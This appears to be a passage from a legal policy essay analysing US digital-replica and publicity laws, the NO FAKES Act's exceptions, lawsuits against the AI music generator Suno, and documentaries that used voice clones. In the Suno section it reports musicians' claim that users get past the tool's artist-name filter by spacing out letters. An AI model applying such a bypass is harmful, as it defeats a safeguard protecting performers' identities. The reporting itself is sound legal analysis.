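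Fowler (2025) calls the act "a gold standard for AI protections", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the disputed phrase favorably, as writing the First Amendment and fair use into the law as an express exemption. This praise has some merit. Judges prefer to avoid constitutional rulings when they can, and Tennessee's wording lets a judge dismiss a claim against a documentary by applying the statute, without declaring any part of it unconstitutional.

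The phrase may also prevent abuse of the list. If someone released an album of cloned vocals and called it a comment on the singer, a judge could ask whether the Constitution protects the album. The words "to the extent" might let a judge exempt only part of a work. If a drama about a singer included a scene in which her replica recommended a brand of whiskey, the exemption could cover the drama but not the endorsement.

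These are real advantages, but a legislature can get them with fewer drawbacks. The older exemptions in California and New York already exclude uses so closely tied to a product that they amount to advertising, so they would not protect the whiskey use. A judge can reject a false claim of satire or comment by looking at the album. Tennessee could move its phrase into a separate sentence stating that the act does not apply to speech the First Amendment protects, and let the five exemptions apply independently. Filmmakers would keep the constitutional defense and gain exemptions they could rely on before shooting.

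The act also reduced the protection for newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry someone else's unlawful advertisement. They used to be liable only if they knew the use was unauthorized, but now they are also liable if they "reasonably should have known". A cautious broadcaster may respond by asking for proof of permission even when the law does not require any.

### Illinois, Montana and Louisiana

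Illinois's 2024 act, HB 4875, covers digital replicas whether or not they replace a performer's own work, although Sheffner's account suggests that it covers only those that do. With that limit, the act would need few exceptions, because a short replica scene in a documentary about a living singer would seldom replace anything she would have recorded. The act's knowledge requirement does not protect the documentary's director, who always knows how the film was made. The director therefore needs an exemption or a constitutional defense.

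Montana's version of the Tennessee law covers only people domiciled in Montana, so a producer can rule out most famous people by checking where they lived. That is simpler than deciding whether a scene counts as criticism. If the law does cover someone, the producer's lawyer should first check whether each exemption stands alone or depends on the First Amendment.

Louisiana's 2022 law relies on a narrow prohibition instead of a long list of exceptions, so it does not cover a biographical film. It covers a fictional film only if the producer intends to create, and does create, "the clear impression" that the performer is really acting in it. A title card stating that the performer took no part would make that impression much less clear, so it might protect the film.

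Louisiana legislators considered a broad digital replica bill in 2024. According to Sheffner, they passed it only after limiting it to sexually explicit images.

### Washington's 2026 law

Washington has returned to a deception test, but one that covers everybody. IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* explains that the state added "forged digital likeness" to its existing publicity statute, effective June 10, 2026. To qualify, the image or audio must be indistinguishable from a genuine depiction, misrepresent the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and be likely to deceive a reasonable person.

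The law protects every person, living or dead, famous or not, wherever they lived. It applies to nonprofit and non-commercial uses as well as advertising, and a plaintiff can recover damages for emotional distress and humiliation. A schoolteacher whose pupils circulate a convincing fake recording of her would have a claim under this law, but not under the replica laws of California, New York or Louisiana.

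The law firm that wrote the summary thinks the statute leaves important questions open, including whether a news organization or documentary maker is liable for digitally reconstructing an event, and whether a clear disclaimer would help. The definition offers a partial answer. If a caption states throughout a scene that a computer reconstructed it, a reasonable viewer is unlikely to be fooled, so the scene should not count as forged. The caption would have to be visible during the scene, since someone may post a clip without the credits. This is harder to do in a drama, because constant captions would ruin it. An explicit exception for news and documentary work would still help, if only because a broadcaster could rely on it without predicting what a jury would find deceptive.

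Washington is unusual because it names non-commercial uses and gives the people harmed by them a personal remedy. But the firm overstates the difference when it calls Washington the only state whose deepfake right "squarely reaches non-commercial speech". Tennessee's ban on making a voice available to the public has no commercial limit, and California's replica clause covers films.

Washington's law also applies regardless of where a person lived. If a New York filmmaker reconstructs the voice of a dead Floridian and releases the film nationally, she could face a claim in Washington even though neither of them had any connection with the state. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld Washington's approach in a dispute over Jimi Hendrix's publicity rights, but it limited its ruling to the facts of that case. A constitutional challenge over a film like the New Yorker's might succeed, but few independent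 producers could afford to bring it.

In practice, a nationally released film has to comply with the law of the strictest state where it is shown. The table lists the uses that the state laws allow without consent.

| State and year | Who is protected | What a maker may do without consent | Main qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2022 | Living professional performers | Almost anything except a scripted film, show or live drama in which the replica seems to play a fictional character | The maker must intend the "clear impression" that the performer took part, and create it |
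| New York, 2020 | Dead performers domiciled in New York | Portray the performer as himself in a film, with any amount of fiction; cast him in a fictional role if the public was unlikely to think the heirs approved | A disclaimer in credits and advertisements was enough for a film |
| New York, 2025 | The same | Parody, satire, commentary, criticism, news, documentary and biography; portray the performer as himself | Only "some degree" of fiction; no exception for a performer as himself in live music |
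| California, 2024 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, documentary and biography; fleeting uses | False-impression condition on documentary and biography; only "some degree" of fiction |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Everyone, living or dead | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; portray a person as himself in an audiovisual work; fleeting uses | Only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use; false-impression condition on portrayals |
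| Illinois, 2024 | Individuals | Distribute a work without knowing that it contains an unauthorized replica | Does not help a director who knows |
| Montana, 2025 | People domiciled in Montana | Follows Tennessee's model | Domicile |
| Washington, 2026 | Everyone, living or dead, wherever they lived | Publish a replica that would not deceive a reasonable person | No clear rule for news, documentary or disclaimers |

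### Lawsuits under the state laws

When Sheffner wrote that he knew of no suit under the replica provisions of the newest laws, Johnny Cash's estate had already sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act, but over a commercial for the college football season. The estate filed the suit in a federal court in Nashville in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports the estate's claim that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer so that the commercial would sound "as close as possible" to Cash. The estate does not allege that anyone used AI, according to The Licensing Letter.

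Coca-Cola filed its answer on May 8, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* reports that the company admitted the voice was not Cash's but denied infringing his rights. The company also argued that the First Amendment bars the claims and that federal law preempts the state ones. The case could show how the act treats human impressionists, because its definition of a voice includes any simulation. The case will not help filmmakers much, because it concerns a soft drink commercial, and Tennessee exempts an advertisement only if it promotes another exempt work.

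Two larger suits concern Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts. Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians brought a class action on August 31, 2026. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) reports that their claims rely on publicity laws in New York, California, Tennessee and other states, not on copyright. The musicians say that Suno encoded their identities in its model so that users can call them up by name.

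In its defense against a likeness suit, Suno compares a prompt that names a musician to a producer who asks a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argues that the First Amendment protects both (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Suno says its software replaces names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians reply that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

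Suno also argues that Congress chose not to protect musical style and that publicity claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". This is its most important argument for other defendants, because it could apply to any song that imitates a singer without copying a recording. But style and voice differ. Isbell's claim is weak if Suno's songs merely sound like his genre, but the comparison with a producer asking for a vibe no longer fits if listeners would think that he was singing.

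*16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported on November 30 that the judge had refused to dismiss the class action against Suno and that 16 more artists, including the Chicks, had joined it. The ruling lets the musicians continue the case but does not establish that Suno broke any law.

Elvis Presley's estate and other rights holders sued Suno under Tennessee's ELVIS Act on November 6, 2026. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that they submitted almost 50 recordings with a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's, a phrase from the act's definition of "voice". They also allege copyright infringement. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorized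 copies, including those in datasets. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts that name specific artists and works with other companies to screen the audio and lyrics users upload.

Presley's estate will probably do better with the act's ban on making a voice available to the public than with its clause on tools, which probably does not cover a general music generator. Suno could answer that its users, not the company, make the songs available.

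Tennessee's exemptions are unlikely to help Suno much. The exemption for portraying a person as himself covers audiovisual works, and a song alone is not one. Most new songs in Presley's voice are not news, criticism or parody either. Suno would have to rely on the First Amendment directly, or on preemption. The exemptions do include a filmmaker's portrayal of Presley, but a filmmaker sued in Tennessee would have to make the same First Amendment argument.

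## Writing the exceptions: what the federal bills do

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to decide which replicas need no permission. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591) uses a closed list. A film, song or broadcast would be exempt if its replica fit one of five descriptions, and otherwise the maker would usually need consent or a First Amendment defense. The No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill introduced in January 2024, used a balancing test. A judge would have weighed the public's interest in a replica against the owner's interest in controlling it.

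### Balancing in the No AI FRAUD Act

The No AI FRAUD Act, H.R. 6943, covered far more than realistic copies. Its definition of a digital depiction included any "replica, imitation, or approximation" of an identifiable person, so a computer-drawn cartoon could have violated it. Much therefore depended on the balancing test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, published in July 2024, lists three factors for the judge to consider:

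- whether the use is commercial
- whether the person is necessary for, and relevant to, the work's main expressive purpose
- whether the use competes with the work of whoever holds the rights, or otherwise lowers its value

All three could have hurt filmmakers. Nearly every professional film is commercial, and the Supreme Court held in *Burstyn* that the First Amendment still protects films sold for profit. Necessity is a harsh standard for art because a judge could find that no singer was necessary to a film about a failed record company, since the director could have left out any one of them.

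A replica that takes a singer's bookings lowers the value of her work, and so does a documentary that exposes her as a fraud, but lost value is a good reason to stop only the replica. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that copyright law counts the sales a song loses when a parody replaces it as harm, but not the sales it loses because the parody makes people think less of it. H.R. 6943 did not distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

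The sponsors also made First Amendment protections "a defense to an alleged violation", according to *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. That clause added nothing, because a defendant can always raise the First Amendment. The magazine objected to the bill's whole design because people who would eventually win still had to go to court and pay for their defense. The bill never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *No AI FRAUD Act*.

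### Why the Copyright Office preferred balancing

In its 2024 report, the Copyright Office called for a new federal replica law under which judges would balance a set of factors. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* reports the Office's reasoning that balancing would avoid overbreadth better than categorical exemptions. A judge weighing factors can protect speech that legislators did not foresee and that would be unlawful under a fixed list of exemptions.

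According to the law firm Schwabe, the Office suggested that a judge might consider whether the use was commercial, whether it was expressive or political, and how relevant the replica was to the purpose of the use. Other suggested factors were whether the user meant to deceive people, labeled the replica and acted in good faith, and how much harm followed. Labeling a reconstruction therefore helps a filmmaker's case under the Office's approach. H.R. 6943's three factors left out deception, labels and good faith, and the bill expressly ruled out a disclaimer as a defense. S. 4591 also rules out that defense, although a label may still help a documentary keep its exception.

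The Copyright Office combined its flexible balancing test with a narrow right. It wanted the law to cover only replicas that "convincingly appear to be the actual individual", and only when someone releases them to the public. It concluded that a right after death was unnecessary, and that if Congress wanted one, it should initially last less than 20 years. Judges would seldom have to apply the test to a right that narrow. H.R. 6943 combined balancing with a very broad right, so even cartoonists would have depended on a judge's opinion.

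### Certainty against flexibility

The table compares S. 4591's list with the Office's factors on four works made without permission. The balancing results are predictions.

| Work | S. 4591's list | The Office's factors |
|---|---|---|
| A documentary in which a labeled replica of a dead senator reads his letters | Exempt, if the label prevents a false impression | Probably lawful |
| A free art installation in which a replica of a dead actress reads new poems | No exception clearly applies | Probably lawful, because it earns nothing, deceives nobody and does little harm |
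| A thriller in which a replica of a living star plays an invented detective | Not exempt | Probably unlawful, because it replaces paid work |
| A news program that recreates a politician's unrecorded remark without a label | Exempt if the replica is relevant and the program is "bona fide" | Uncertain, because the subject is political but the program misleads viewers |

The list of exceptions works better for the documentary. A balancing test would probably protect the film too, but only after a lawsuit, and a distributor deciding whether to buy it needs an answer before its release. Ramsey made this complaint about H.R. 6943 to the Senate. The art installation is harmless but fits none of the listed categories, so balancing suits it better.

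The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes S. 4591 for its "finite, closed list" of exceptions. It argues that the bill will probably make some works illegal when people produce them with AI, even though courts have already held such works constitutional. The First Amendment would still protect those works, as the bill's supporters can reply, but the artist would have to win under whichever of the courts' tests the judge chose.

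Copyright law combines specific exemptions, including one for libraries, with the flexible general defense of fair use. A replica law could do the same by keeping its list of exemptions and adding a defense for other expressive uses. In applying that defense, a judge would ask whether the replica substitutes for the person's work and whether it misleads the audience. Commercial use should not count against the defendant, for the reason given in *Burstyn*. The statute should also state that listed uses are exempt without balancing. Otherwise a judge might treat the general defense as an extra condition, and documentary makers would lose the certainty the list gave them.

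### The five exceptions in S. 4591

The list of exceptions is in subsection (c)(5) of the committee substitute, the text the Judiciary Committee sent to the full U.S. Senate. Its categories resemble California's and New York's, but several conditions are new.

**News.** A person may use a replica in a "bona fide" news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account if the replica is the subject of the report or "materially relevant" to that subject. A station could play the fake Biden call in a story about the call, because the replica is the subject. It could also use a replica of a judge's voice to read the transcript of an unrecorded hearing, because her words are relevant to the story. It could not clone a retired newsreader to present the evening news. The relevance condition sensibly separates reporting on a person from replacing one. The word "account" probably extends the exception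 to newspapers and websites.

Unlike the documentary exception, the news exception has no false-impression condition. A program that recreates a politician's remark without a label could therefore be lawful as news and unlawful as a documentary. Many programs could be either, and their producers will naturally call them public affairs broadcasts. A judge might find that an unlabeled fake is not "bona fide" news, but Congress could settle this by requiring news programs to label a replica unless they present it as fake.

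**Documentary, history and biography.** A replica may represent the person as himself "in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner", with some fictionalization. The exception does not apply if the replica makes the work seem an authentic recording in which he took part. The words "as the individual" avoid the problem in New York's law, since under them a dead actor's replica could not play a Civil War general just because the film is historical. The word "manner" describes the portrayal and not the whole film, so a spy thriller with one scene of a real president at a real summit could use the exception for that scene.

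**Film music.** When a replica is part of "a musical sound recording that is synchronized to accompany" a film, the documentary exception applies only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. Tennessee's law has the same circular phrase, but here it applies only to songs.

A studio making a biographical film about a dead singer can license her old recordings from the record company, hire an impressionist, or clone her voice to make new recordings of her songs. If it clones her voice, the exemption may cover the dialogue but not the songs. This rule is probably meant to stop studios from using a clone to avoid paying for the originals, which is a real case of substitution. But it also covers songs she wrote and never recorded, which have no original to license. Congress could limit the rule to songs for which an authentic recording is available.

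The rule's scope is also unclear because S. 4591 does not define "sound recording", and the Copyright Act's definition excludes the sounds that accompany a film. A studio could argue that the special rule therefore does not apply to vocals generated only for its film. If that argument succeeded, the rule would cover little except cloned songs that were also released separately.

**Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody.** This exception covers any kind of work, including songs and social media posts, and has no false-impression condition. But the use must be "consistent with the public interest" in bona fide speech of these kinds. That wording is the most disputed in the list.

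The bill's exception for fleeting or negligible uses is narrower than New York's, which also covers incidental uses. If a television in the background of a bar scene shows a replica of a well-known newsreader for four minutes, the replica is incidental to the story, but four minutes is not fleeting, and a judge might not consider it negligible. Adding "incidental" would protect the scene without helping anyone who wants to replace a performer.

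**Advertisements.** A studio may use the replica in a trailer or poster for an exempt work if the replica is relevant to the work's subject. For example, a trailer for a biography can include a replica of its subject, but a studio that used a two-second replica of a star in a film about something else could not make her the focus of the trailer.

All five exceptions disappear if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The bill takes its definition from the federal criminal law on the sexual exploitation of children, which covers simulated acts as well as real ones. A drama about a president's affair would therefore lose its exception for a love scene in which his replica simulated intercourse, even if the scene showed no nudity. The definition could also cover a news report that shows part of a sexual deepfake to condemn it, though the reporter could describe the deepfake instead.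 Since the aim is to protect people from sexual humiliation, Congress could keep the strict rule for living people and use a narrower definition, limited to graphic depictions, for historical drama about the dead.

### Libraries and schools

A separate subsection, (c)(4), exempts some institutions from liability whatever the replica shows. A nonprofit library or archive qualifies if it meets five conditions:

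- It is eligible for the library exemption in copyright law.
- Its collections are open to the public or to outside researchers.
- It has a public service mission.
- Its trained staff or volunteers provide the usual professional services.
- Its collections consist of lawfully acquired or licensed material.

An archive that collects election deepfakes for historians can therefore show them without having to decide whether each one counts as scholarship. The exemption still applies when the material is sexually explicit, because the bill then withdraws only the (c)(5) exceptions.

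Accredited nonprofit schools and universities are exempt for activities with no direct or indirect commercial purpose. The exemption extends to employees acting within their jobs, but not to students. A professor can show her class a replica of Lincoln giving a speech, but a student who posts his own version online has to rely on the historical exception. Museums are not listed, so unless a museum qualifies as a library or archive, its talking replica of a soldier has to fit one of the listed exceptions, as a filmmaker's would. The museum can lose that exception if visitors take the display for a genuine recording.

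### From the 2023 draft to the 2026 bill

The basic categories of exceptions in the NO FAKES Act have changed little since the first version, while the rest of the bill has grown. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts four appearances in about three years, as a discussion draft in 2023 and as bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The 2023 draft already exempted news, documentary and biography, criticism and parody, and minor uses. The Copyright Office's summary mentions no relevance condition for news, no film-music rule and no exemption for libraries. It describes the exempt minor uses as "de minimis or incidental", so the sponsors have since removed "incidental", the word that would protect the bar scene. The draft gave heirs rights for 70 years without requiring renewal, had no safe harbors for technology companies and left all state laws in place.

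By 2025 the bill had a takedown procedure for online platforms and would have "largely" preempted state laws, according to Senator Klobuchar's office. It exempted from preemption state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, and the version introduced on May 20, 2026 kept that exemption. The 2026 version added a counter-notice procedure for people whose work a platform removes.

According to ArcaMax, the committee then adopted without objection a manager's amendment to the May bill that limited liability. The reported bill adds a defense for purely coincidental resemblance. It also deletes references to "producing" a replica from the exceptions, which fits a law that punishes only release to the public. For filmmakers, the worst change was a new clause that counts the sale of any old film or recording as use of a dead person's likeness, which would make it easier for heirs to renew the right.

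The film studios changed their position most visibly. In May 2024 the Motion Picture Association warned the Copyright Office that a right lasting after death would be more vulnerable under the First Amendment when it applied to expressive works. But the association endorsed the 2025 bill, which could protect a person for up to 70 years after death. The bill's preemption clause is a plausible reason for the change, because a studio releases films in every state and would rather follow one law than 50. The clause would have left older state laws in place but stopped most new ones from applying to films.

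SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, barely had to change its position, since it had supported federal protection in its first comments to the Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI had also endorsed the 2025 bill, and it has an obvious reason to like the current text, which includes a safe harbor for general-purpose tools that the 2023 draft lacked. Libraries gained an exemption. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, had told the Copyright Office that protecting celebrities but not the general public would be unfair, and S. 4591 protects everyone.

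By June 2026, supporters of the NO FAKES Act included Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). In *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act*, Patience (2026) reports that the National Association of Broadcasters told congressional leaders in a June 10 letter that the bill preserves First Amendment protections. Broadcasters face less risk from the bill than most speakers because they have an exception for news and can avoid liability by promptly withdrawing a program.

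In a press release, the record companies' trade group, RIAA (2026), pointed to support in the White House's legislative framework for AI, quoting a recommendation for "clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting, and other expressive works" that the First Amendment protects. The phrase "other expressive works" makes this an open list, which S. 4591 does not have.

### Which state laws would survive

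S. 4591 would preempt, or displace, state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against a digital replica in an "expressive work", a term it does not define. Because the clause covers only expressive works, states could still regulate replicas in advertisements and on merchandise. Claims over human impressionists would also continue, since an impression is not a digital replica.

The bill then preserves three groups of state claims, even over films and songs:

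- claims regarding digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, under a statute or under judge-made law
- claims under statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date
- claims against suppliers of replica tools that existed on January 2, 2025

The table applies the cut-off to the main state laws on replicas in films and songs.

| State law | In existence on January 2, 2025? | Probable effect of S. 4591 |
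|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2022 | Yes | Survives |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Yes | Survives, including the claim against tool suppliers |
| Illinois, 2024 | Yes | Survives |
| California, 2024 | Yes, in effect for one day | Survives |
| New York, 2025 amendment | No | Loses the consent rule; the fate of the 2020 deception rule is unclear |
| Montana, 2025 | No | Displaced for expressive works |
| Washington, 2026 amendment | No | Displaced for expressive works, unless a claim fits the sexual or election category |

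California's law took effect on January 1, 2025, which may explain the unusual cut-off date. New York is the hardest case because its legislature replaced one right with another in December 2025. The new right came after the cut-off, and the old one is no longer in state law. A judge might let heirs sue only when they could have won under both versions, which would restore the deception test in practice. Or a judge might find that no replica claim over films survives in New York.

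Older publicity laws that do not mention replicas would probably survive as well. The bill preserves common-law (judge-made) claims, and few if any courts had created one specifically about replicas by 2025, so the clause makes more sense if it covers ordinary publicity claims that involve a replica. On that reading, the voice actors who sued Lovo could still bring the same claims if the bill became law.

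A filmmaker would therefore have to satisfy the federal law and every surviving state law that applied to her film. A biography that fits the federal exception could still face a claim in Tennessee, where the exemptions depend on the First Amendment and the right may never expire. Conversely, Tennessee's exemption for portraying a person as himself could cover a comedy about a film star's ghost, but the federal exception probably would not, so the producer would need consent.

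The cut-off might also discourage states from fixing their laws. If Tennessee rewrote its exemptions in 2027 so that each applied independently, a defendant could argue that the amended claim did not exist on January 2, 2025. Judges would probably accept an amendment that only narrows liability, but the bill does not address the question.

JD Supra's *AI and Deepfakes* notes that the Copyright Office advised against full preemption, and a state may have good reasons to protect its residents more strongly than Congress does. Congress could allow stronger state laws but bar states from imposing liability for a replica that the federal exceptions protect. States would keep their own rights and remedies, and documentary makers could rely on the same list of exceptions in every state.

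### The bill's progress in Congress

Sixteen senators, eight from each party, introduced S. 4591, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8915. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Senator Grassley reported the amended text on June 24, placing it on the Senate's calendar.

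The committee vote was unanimous, but Complete Music Update (2026) reports that three Republican members raised free speech concerns, including Ted Cruz, who questioned the protection for parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged the committee that week not to advance the bill.

On September 30, Senator Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, a request that any one senator can block. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it alone, Raw Story reported. Senate leaders could instead schedule a debate and a recorded vote, but ending the debate would normally take 60 votes and several days of the Senate's time. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

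## Protecting documentary and biographical works

Documentary makers were using replicas before most replica laws existed. They have used them mainly to read a dead person's writing in something like that person's voice and to hide the faces of living witnesses.

The best-known case is *Roadrunner* (2021), Morgan Neville's film about the chef and television host Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. Neville had a software company clone Bourdain's voice to speak about 45 seconds of lines that Bourdain had written but that Neville had no recording of. One comes from an email in which Bourdain asked a friend whether he was happy. The film does not mention the clone. Viewers found out when Neville discussed it in interviews around the release, and many felt cheated even though Bourdain had written the words. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and his literary executor, but Ottavia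 Busia-Bourdain, Bourdain's estranged wife, publicly denied giving approval.

Andrew Rossi's Netflix series *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) used the same technique much more heavily. Warhol had dictated his diaries by telephone, and a clone of his voice reads from them throughout the series. The clone was built from about three minutes of recordings and guided by an actor's performance. The Andy Warhol Foundation agreed to this, and the series discloses it in an early notice. The reaction was mild, and some reviewers thought the slightly mechanical voice suited an artist who had said he wanted to be a machine.

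Viewers may object to a voice clone even when the family consents and the program discloses it. In *American Murder: Gabby Petito* (2025), another Netflix series, a clone of Petito's voice reads her journals and text messages. Her fiancé killed her in 2021, so she had no say, but her family gave permission and an opening notice explained the technique. Many viewers still found it disturbing.

David France's *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows gay and lesbian people escaping persecution. Blurring their faces would have hidden their expressions, so France's effects team replaced their faces with those of volunteers, many of them activists in New York. The volunteers consented, the film explains the disguise at the start, and the new faces have a faint softness that reminds viewers of the disguise. When one man decides to go public, his disguise dissolves on screen. Critics admired the technique,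 and the film made the Academy Awards shortlist for visual effects. Netflix's *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* (2026), about a British nurse serving life sentences for murdering babies, took a similar approach. The film disclosed that it had digitally disguised some interviewees, but viewers complained that the artificial faces were distracting.

Adam Bhala Lough made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) after he failed to get an interview with Altman, the head of OpenAI. He commissioned a talking replica of Altman without his consent and interviewed that instead, though the film's title disclosed the deepfake. *On Top* is a less confrontational example. The Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) quotes a codirector of the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, as saying that projects like it show filmmakers using AI tools "consentfully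 and thoughtfully".

The only film that caused a lasting scandal was also the only one that kept its replica secret. Lough's film suggests that audiences will accept a replica made without consent if they know what they are watching, though a handful of films can't prove much about audiences.

### How the federal exception would treat these films

The documentary exception in S. 4591, as the U.S. Senate committee approved it, depends on three phrases: "as the individual", "some degree of fictionalization", and the "false impression" that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. The table gives predictions of how the exception would have applied to five of the films if the bill had been law when they were released.

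| Film | Whose replica? | Does the maker need the exception? | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadrunner* | Bourdain | Yes, unless whoever holds his rights signed a license | Doubtful, because viewers had no notice |
| *The Andy Warhol Diaries* | Warhol | No, if the foundation holds the rights and signed a license | Probably, because of the notice |
| *American Murder: Gabby Petito* | Petito | No, if her heirs signed a license | Probably, because of the notice |
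| *Welcome to Chechnya* | The volunteers | No, if they signed licenses | No, because they do not appear as themselves |
| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | Altman | Yes | Yes, and the exception for commentary might too |

The bill covers only conduct after its enactment, but that includes streaming films released earlier, so a service that kept offering *Roadrunner* could face a claim. Conduct under a license that predates the law is exempt, but Neville's assurance from people close to Bourdain would be a weak substitute for one, because the bill requires a signed document for any new license from heirs.

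France would have needed more paperwork, because each volunteer's license would have to be in writing, describe the intended use, and last no more than ten years. The bill would let him keep the film in circulation after the licenses expired. The refugees would have no claim over their altered faces, because nobody can identify them. Future filmmakers could protect witnesses more simply by using computer-generated faces, which would need no license if they resemble no real person.

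The phrase "as the individual" works well in drama. In 2026, the producers of *As Deep as the Grave*, a film about real archaeologists, announced that a replica of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, would play a priest. The film is historical, but Kilmer does not appear as himself, so the producers could not use the exception. They don't need it because they have his family's consent.

The phrase "as the individual in a documentary" works less well for narrators. Suppose a company clones a famous living broadcaster to narrate a nature documentary, with a notice at the start. The broadcaster arguably fits that description, and the notice prevents any false impression. So the company may be able to replace him without paying, even though this is the kind of lost work that best justifies a replica law. Congress could borrow the relevance condition from the news exception and require that the person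 be a subject of the film, as Bourdain, Warhol and Petito were.

A judge could read "some degree of fictionalization" as permission for any amount of invention, since the phrase follows the word "including" and so seems only to give an example. Or she could read "some degree" as a limit, which is risky for ordinary historical drama, where writers merge several people into one and invent private conversations. California and New York courts protected that kind of invention in *De Havilland* and *Porco*, when actors played the real people.

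The limit also conflicts with the false-impression condition. The more a filmmaker invents, the less likely viewers are to mistake her film for a record of events. Viewers would know that a drama in which a replica of Bourdain opens a restaurant on Mars was fiction, but a replica reading his actual email fooled almost everyone. A filmmaker could therefore lose the exception for inventing too much or for being so accurate that viewers are misled. If deception is the harm, Congress should drop the limit on fiction, as New York's 2020 law did, and rely on the false-impression condition.

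Whether *Roadrunner* creates a "false impression" depends largely on what counts as "the work". If it is the whole film, viewers were right to think they were watching a genuine documentary full of real footage of Bourdain, so the 45 seconds do not matter and the film is exempt. If it is the email alone, the audience mistook the clip for an authentic recording, and the exemption is lost. The bill's list of things that can seem authentic includes a "sound recording" and an "image", which favors looking at the individual clip. Judges will probably do so, because otherwise a filmmaker could put one fabricated confession in an honest film and keep the exemption.

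The bill also doesn't specify whose impression counts, although some viewers are easier to mislead than others. Courts would probably apply a reasonable-viewer standard, but the bill should state that standard and specify that the viewer has seen the film as released, with its titles and captions. Unlike California's law, the bill doesn't consider the maker's intent, so a filmmaker can lose the exception because viewers missed a caption she included in good faith.

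### Whether a seamless reconstruction loses protection

A good reconstruction works because it looks and sounds real. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, therefore concludes that the condition "swallows the exception". FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* addresses the 2025 bill, which had essentially the same condition. It opens with a fourth-grade teacher who shows her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy and faces thousands of dollars in damages. Its other examples include a documentary maker who fills a gap in archival footage, a writer who reenacts a leaked but genuine conversation, and a scholar who uses a recreated voice in research.

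S. 4591 now exempts the teacher, at least if she works for an accredited nonprofit school. The other examples are harder to answer. Even so, FIRE goes too far when it suggests that any realistic recreation would lose protection. The bill covers only "highly realistic" replicas, so if realism alone created a false impression, the documentary exception would never apply. A court is unlikely to accept that result.

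A judge would therefore have to consider context. No reasonable viewer thinks that someone filmed Lincoln at Gettysburg, so a perfect replica of him giving the speech is safe even without a caption. But President Kennedy recorded some of his telephone calls, and few viewers could tell a real one from a clone, so an unlabeled reconstruction of a call would probably lose the exception, however accurate it was. The condition most restricts documentaries about the past hundred years or so, when cameras and microphones were common enough to make a fake plausible but did not record most of what happened. Documentary makers also have the most gaps to fill in that period.

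The sponsors think the documentary exception should carry a condition. After the committee vote in June 2026, Senator Blackburn said people deserve protection from "deceptive deepfakes and digital impersonation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from her office, gives two examples of the problem: "Heart on My Sleeve" and a faked recording of a Maryland school principal making racist remarks, which led to the arrest of the school's athletic director. Neither is a documentary, but without the condition somebody could add narration to the fake recording, call the result a documentary and claim the exception. Broadcasters make a related argument about their newsreaders, warning in a letter quoted in TV Technology's *Broadcasters Back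 NO FAKES Act* that cloned voices and images can break the public's trust in them.

Documentary makers have made a better case for the condition than the senators have. The Archival Producers Alliance's open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, describes an "implicit promise to the audience" that media presented as authentic is authentic. It also warns that generated material passes from one film into others and risks "forever muddying the historical record", as quoted in Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024). A director in 2040 who needs footage of Bourdain may reuse the email reading from *Roadrunner* without knowing that Bourdain never spoke it.

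S. 4591 does little about that harm. With a license from Bourdain's heirs, Neville could have kept the same secret without violating the bill, and the later director would be just as misled.

### What a label should do

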